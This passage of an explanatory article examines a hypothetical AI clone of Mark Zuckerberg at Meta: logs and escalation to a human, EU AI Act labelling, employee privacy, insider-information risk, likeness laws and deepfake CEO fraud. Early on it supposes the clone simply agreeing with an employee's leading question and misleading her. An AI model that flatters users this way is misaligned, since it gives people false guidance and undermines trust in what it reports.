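A useful log records the question, the answer, the documents the search found, the clone's instructions at the time and the version of the model. With these, engineers could find out why the clone said yes. It may have used an old memo, or simply agreed when Leila wrote "We should drop this, right?" Engineers could also search the logs for other employees who had received the same advice and warn them.

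The clone needs a button that sends the question to a named person who must answer within, say, two working days. If employees asked 2,000 questions a week and the clone passed on 2 per cent, Zuckerberg's office would receive 40. His staff could probably settle 30, and he could answer the other ten in half an hour at three minutes each. His answers would also give the clone new material on the subjects where it was weakest.

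The route to a human would have helped Leila most, because only a person could have told her what Zuckerberg wanted. The label and citation would have shown her that the clone was guessing. The log would have helped only after the damage was done.

Quartz warns that employees who lose trust in such a bot may not regain trust in it or in the boss it imitates. That gives Zuckerberg a selfish reason to want these safeguards. If he blames Leila for believing the clone, her colleagues will probably stop using it.

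### Does the law require a label?

The European Union requires disclosure that a clone is an AI, with some exceptions. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026 and contains three duties that matter for a clone. The provider of a system that talks to people must make sure they know it is an AI, unless that is obvious. The provider of a system that generates sound, pictures, video or text must mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect. An organisation that uses a system to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial.

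The EU changed the Act's timetable shortly before that date with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July. According to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, the Omnibus kept Article 50's start date but gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. That extension has now expired. The Omnibus also postponed the stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including some used in employment, to 2 December 2027. A clone that comments on a product plan would probably not count as high-risk, but one that helped to evaluate staff or decide promotions could.

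Keeping the clone inside the company would not in itself exempt Meta from these duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a company that builds a chatbot and puts it into service in the EU for its own use is a provider. If the system makes deepfakes, the company is also the "deployer", the Act's word for whoever uses a system under its own authority. The duties would also cover a limited trial, because the exemption for research and testing does not include tests in real-world conditions. They would therefore apply if employees in Meta's Dublin office tried the clone, but not if only staff in California used it.

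The guidelines' examples of deepfakes include one similar to the reported clone, a video in which a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates employees on the past year. The clone would hold live conversations instead, but it would also show a real person saying things he never said.

Meta might argue that its staff know they are talking to software. The European Commission accepts this argument for an internal assistant used by trained employees who understand AI, but only where there is almost no doubt, and it says that realistic avatars in virtual reality don't qualify. The exception also covers only the duty to tell people they are talking to an AI. For deepfakes, the test is whether the content would falsely appear authentic to its likely audience. Meta could dispute that the clone meets this test, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding. But a visible label costs almost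 nothing, while the fine for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

One prominent notice before the first conversation is usually enough, but it cannot be hidden in the terms and conditions. The system must also identify itself when someone asks what it is.

None of this would have protected Leila. She knew she was talking to an AI, but not whether Zuckerberg agreed with what it said, and Article 50 does not require anyone to tell her.

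### Who may read the conversations?

The logs that make the clone accountable also record what employees told it. Leila may have mentioned that her manager is hopeless or that she is thinking of leaving. Many Meta employees already distrust the company's monitoring, and those in Europe have some legal protection.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an employer to have a lawful basis and a specific purpose for processing personal data, and to collect only the data necessary for that purpose. Consent is rarely a sound basis at work, because employees may not feel free to refuse. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect the privacy of an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a work account and dismissed him. The court told national courts to ask whether the employer had warned its staff,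 how far the monitoring went, what justified it and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. In Germany, an elected works council has a say over technical systems that can monitor employees.

Meta could probably justify keeping Leila's conversation for a few months so that a small team could investigate errors. Using the same record to rate her loyalty or tell Zuckerberg which managers are unpopular would be much harder to justify.

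The AI Act also bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. A voice system that recognised from Leila's tone that she was upset, and softened its reply, might break this rule even if Meta meant it kindly. For its European staff, Meta might therefore have to switch off part of what makes a talking clone feel natural.

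### What if the clone knows a secret?

Suppose the clone tells Leila to drop the captions because Meta is about to buy a company that makes better ones. If investors would consider the purchase important, Leila now holds what American law calls material non-public information. She could break insider-trading law by buying the other company's shares, or by passing the news to a friend who buys them. Selling Meta shares could also be illegal if the news was likely to affect Meta's share price.

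Telling her is not necessarily illegal. Regulation FD, the American rule against giving selected investors important information early, does not cover confidential communication with a company's own employees. But companies normally restrict such information to people who need it and track who has it. If the clone mentioned the purchase to 300 product managers in an afternoon, they would all become insiders, and Meta might not notice. Its lawyers would then have to use the logs to find them and stop them from trading. Meta would do far better to keep unannounced deals and financial results out of the clone's material. If Meta ever let outsiders talk to the clone, Regulation FD would become a direct problem, since some of them would be shareholders or analysts.

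### Does Zuckerberg's likeness need legal protection?

Laws on digital replicas mainly protect people from being copied without permission or under unfair contracts. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice as well as their name and image. A California law in force since January 2025 covers contract clauses that allow a replica to do work the person would otherwise have done. Such a clause is unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it.

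Zuckerberg is reportedly helping to make his own clone, controls the company that owns it and can easily afford lawyers. These laws would matter much more to a creator who signed a standard form to get an AI double and later found it selling something she dislikes. For Zuckerberg, the practical question left open is what would happen to the clone if he left Meta, and a short written agreement could settle that.

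### Could a fake Zuckerberg exploit the real clone?

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message supposedly from the chief financial officer asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud until joining a video call with deepfakes of the finance chief and several colleagues, and then made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million ($25 million).

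Newer cases involve larger sums. On 5 November 2026, American prosecutors announced charges against three people accused of stealing about $129 million by impersonating chief executives and lawyers. According to ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), an Associated Press story, they targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half. An accounts employee would get an email from the "chief executive" about a confidential deal, followed by a phone or video call in which AI copied the executive's voice and sometimes the face. The caller then referred the employee to a fake lawyer, who gave payment instructions. No court has convicted them.

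Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, argues that the fakes did not need to be perfect, because the companies' procedures let a convincing voice authorise a payment. The fake lawyer's voice was there to stop anyone from checking. Senior people can fall for these scams too. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Italy's top bank hit by an AI messaging scam*, reported that an Italian bank lost nearly €100 million in a messaging scam after its chairman believed he was talking to a lawyer.

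It is unclear how common this is. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) describes a survey in which three quarters of cybersecurity leaders said their organisation had faced a suspected deepfake incident in the past year. A quarter of victims had lost more than $1 million. Some of the suspected incidents may have been false alarms.

An official clone could make fake ones harder to spot. At present, an odd smile or a delay before each reply gives an employee a reason to hang up. Once Meta's staff are used to a synthetic Zuckerberg with those same flaws, a fraudster can say, "This is Mark's AI, he asked me to call you." Employees might also become more cautious, because talking to a clone every week may teach them that a familiar face doesn't prove who is calling. No experiment has tested which effect is stronger. Anyone can already copy Zuckerberg's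 voice from public recordings, so the clone gives fraudsters little new material, though a thief who stole Meta's own model would get a better copy.

The most useful defence is to confine the clone to one internal application that employees must sign in to, and never let it call, email or message anyone first. Staff then need to remember only that any artificial Zuckerberg that contacts them is a fraud. Meta would lose this protection if it sent the clone into video meetings or put it on WhatsApp.

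Meta should also bar the clone from approving payments, changing bank details or asking for passwords, and tell everyone that it can't do these things. The same limit should apply to calls from the real Zuckerberg. A payment should need a second approver and a call back to a number from the company's own directory. Staff shouldn't trust a number supplied by the caller, as the fake lawyers in the American case illustrate. Even if users have to sign in, an outsider with a stolen account could question the clone about strategy. Meta could reduce that risk by limiting what each account can retrieve and watching for unusual numbers of questions.

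### Isn't this how companies already work?

Few employees at a company of Meta's size hear the chief executive's wishes directly. A vice-president leaves a meeting and tells a director that "Mark wants us to focus", the director tells Leila's manager, and by the time the message reaches Leila it has become a reason to drop the captions. No one logs these conversations or attaches a citation. A defender of the clone can fairly say that it should be compared with this secondhand reporting, not with a private talk with Zuckerberg.

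Suppose each person passes on Zuckerberg's view correctly 90 per cent of the time, and nobody corrects anyone else's mistakes. After three people the message is right about 73 per cent of the time, and after four about 66 per cent. A clone that was right 70 per cent of the time would be more reliable than the chain of four, slightly less reliable than the chain of three, and much less reliable than a single person who had been in the room.

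The clone compares best when Zuckerberg has recently spoken clearly on the subject. It can give Leila his exact words and the date, and it has no budget to defend, whereas a vice-president who dislikes the captions may interpret Zuckerberg's words to suit himself. A junior employee in a distant office would gain the most, because her chain of command is the longest.

On questions Zuckerberg has never considered, human intermediaries have the advantage over the clone. A good manager can tell Leila, "I don't know, I'll ask him on Thursday," and will have to face her if the answer is wrong. The manager may also know things that nobody wrote down. People usually discount hearsay because they know that "Mark wants" often means "I want", but they have had no practice in discounting what they hear from a clone with Zuckerberg's face.

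The clone's mistakes could also be harder to catch than a vice-president's. A vice-president who misunderstands Zuckerberg misleads one division, and someone from another division may notice the contradiction. If the clone misleads every team in the same way, their agreement will look like confirmation. Leila might check with a colleague on another product, hear that "Mark" had told him the same thing, and feel sure the answer was right.
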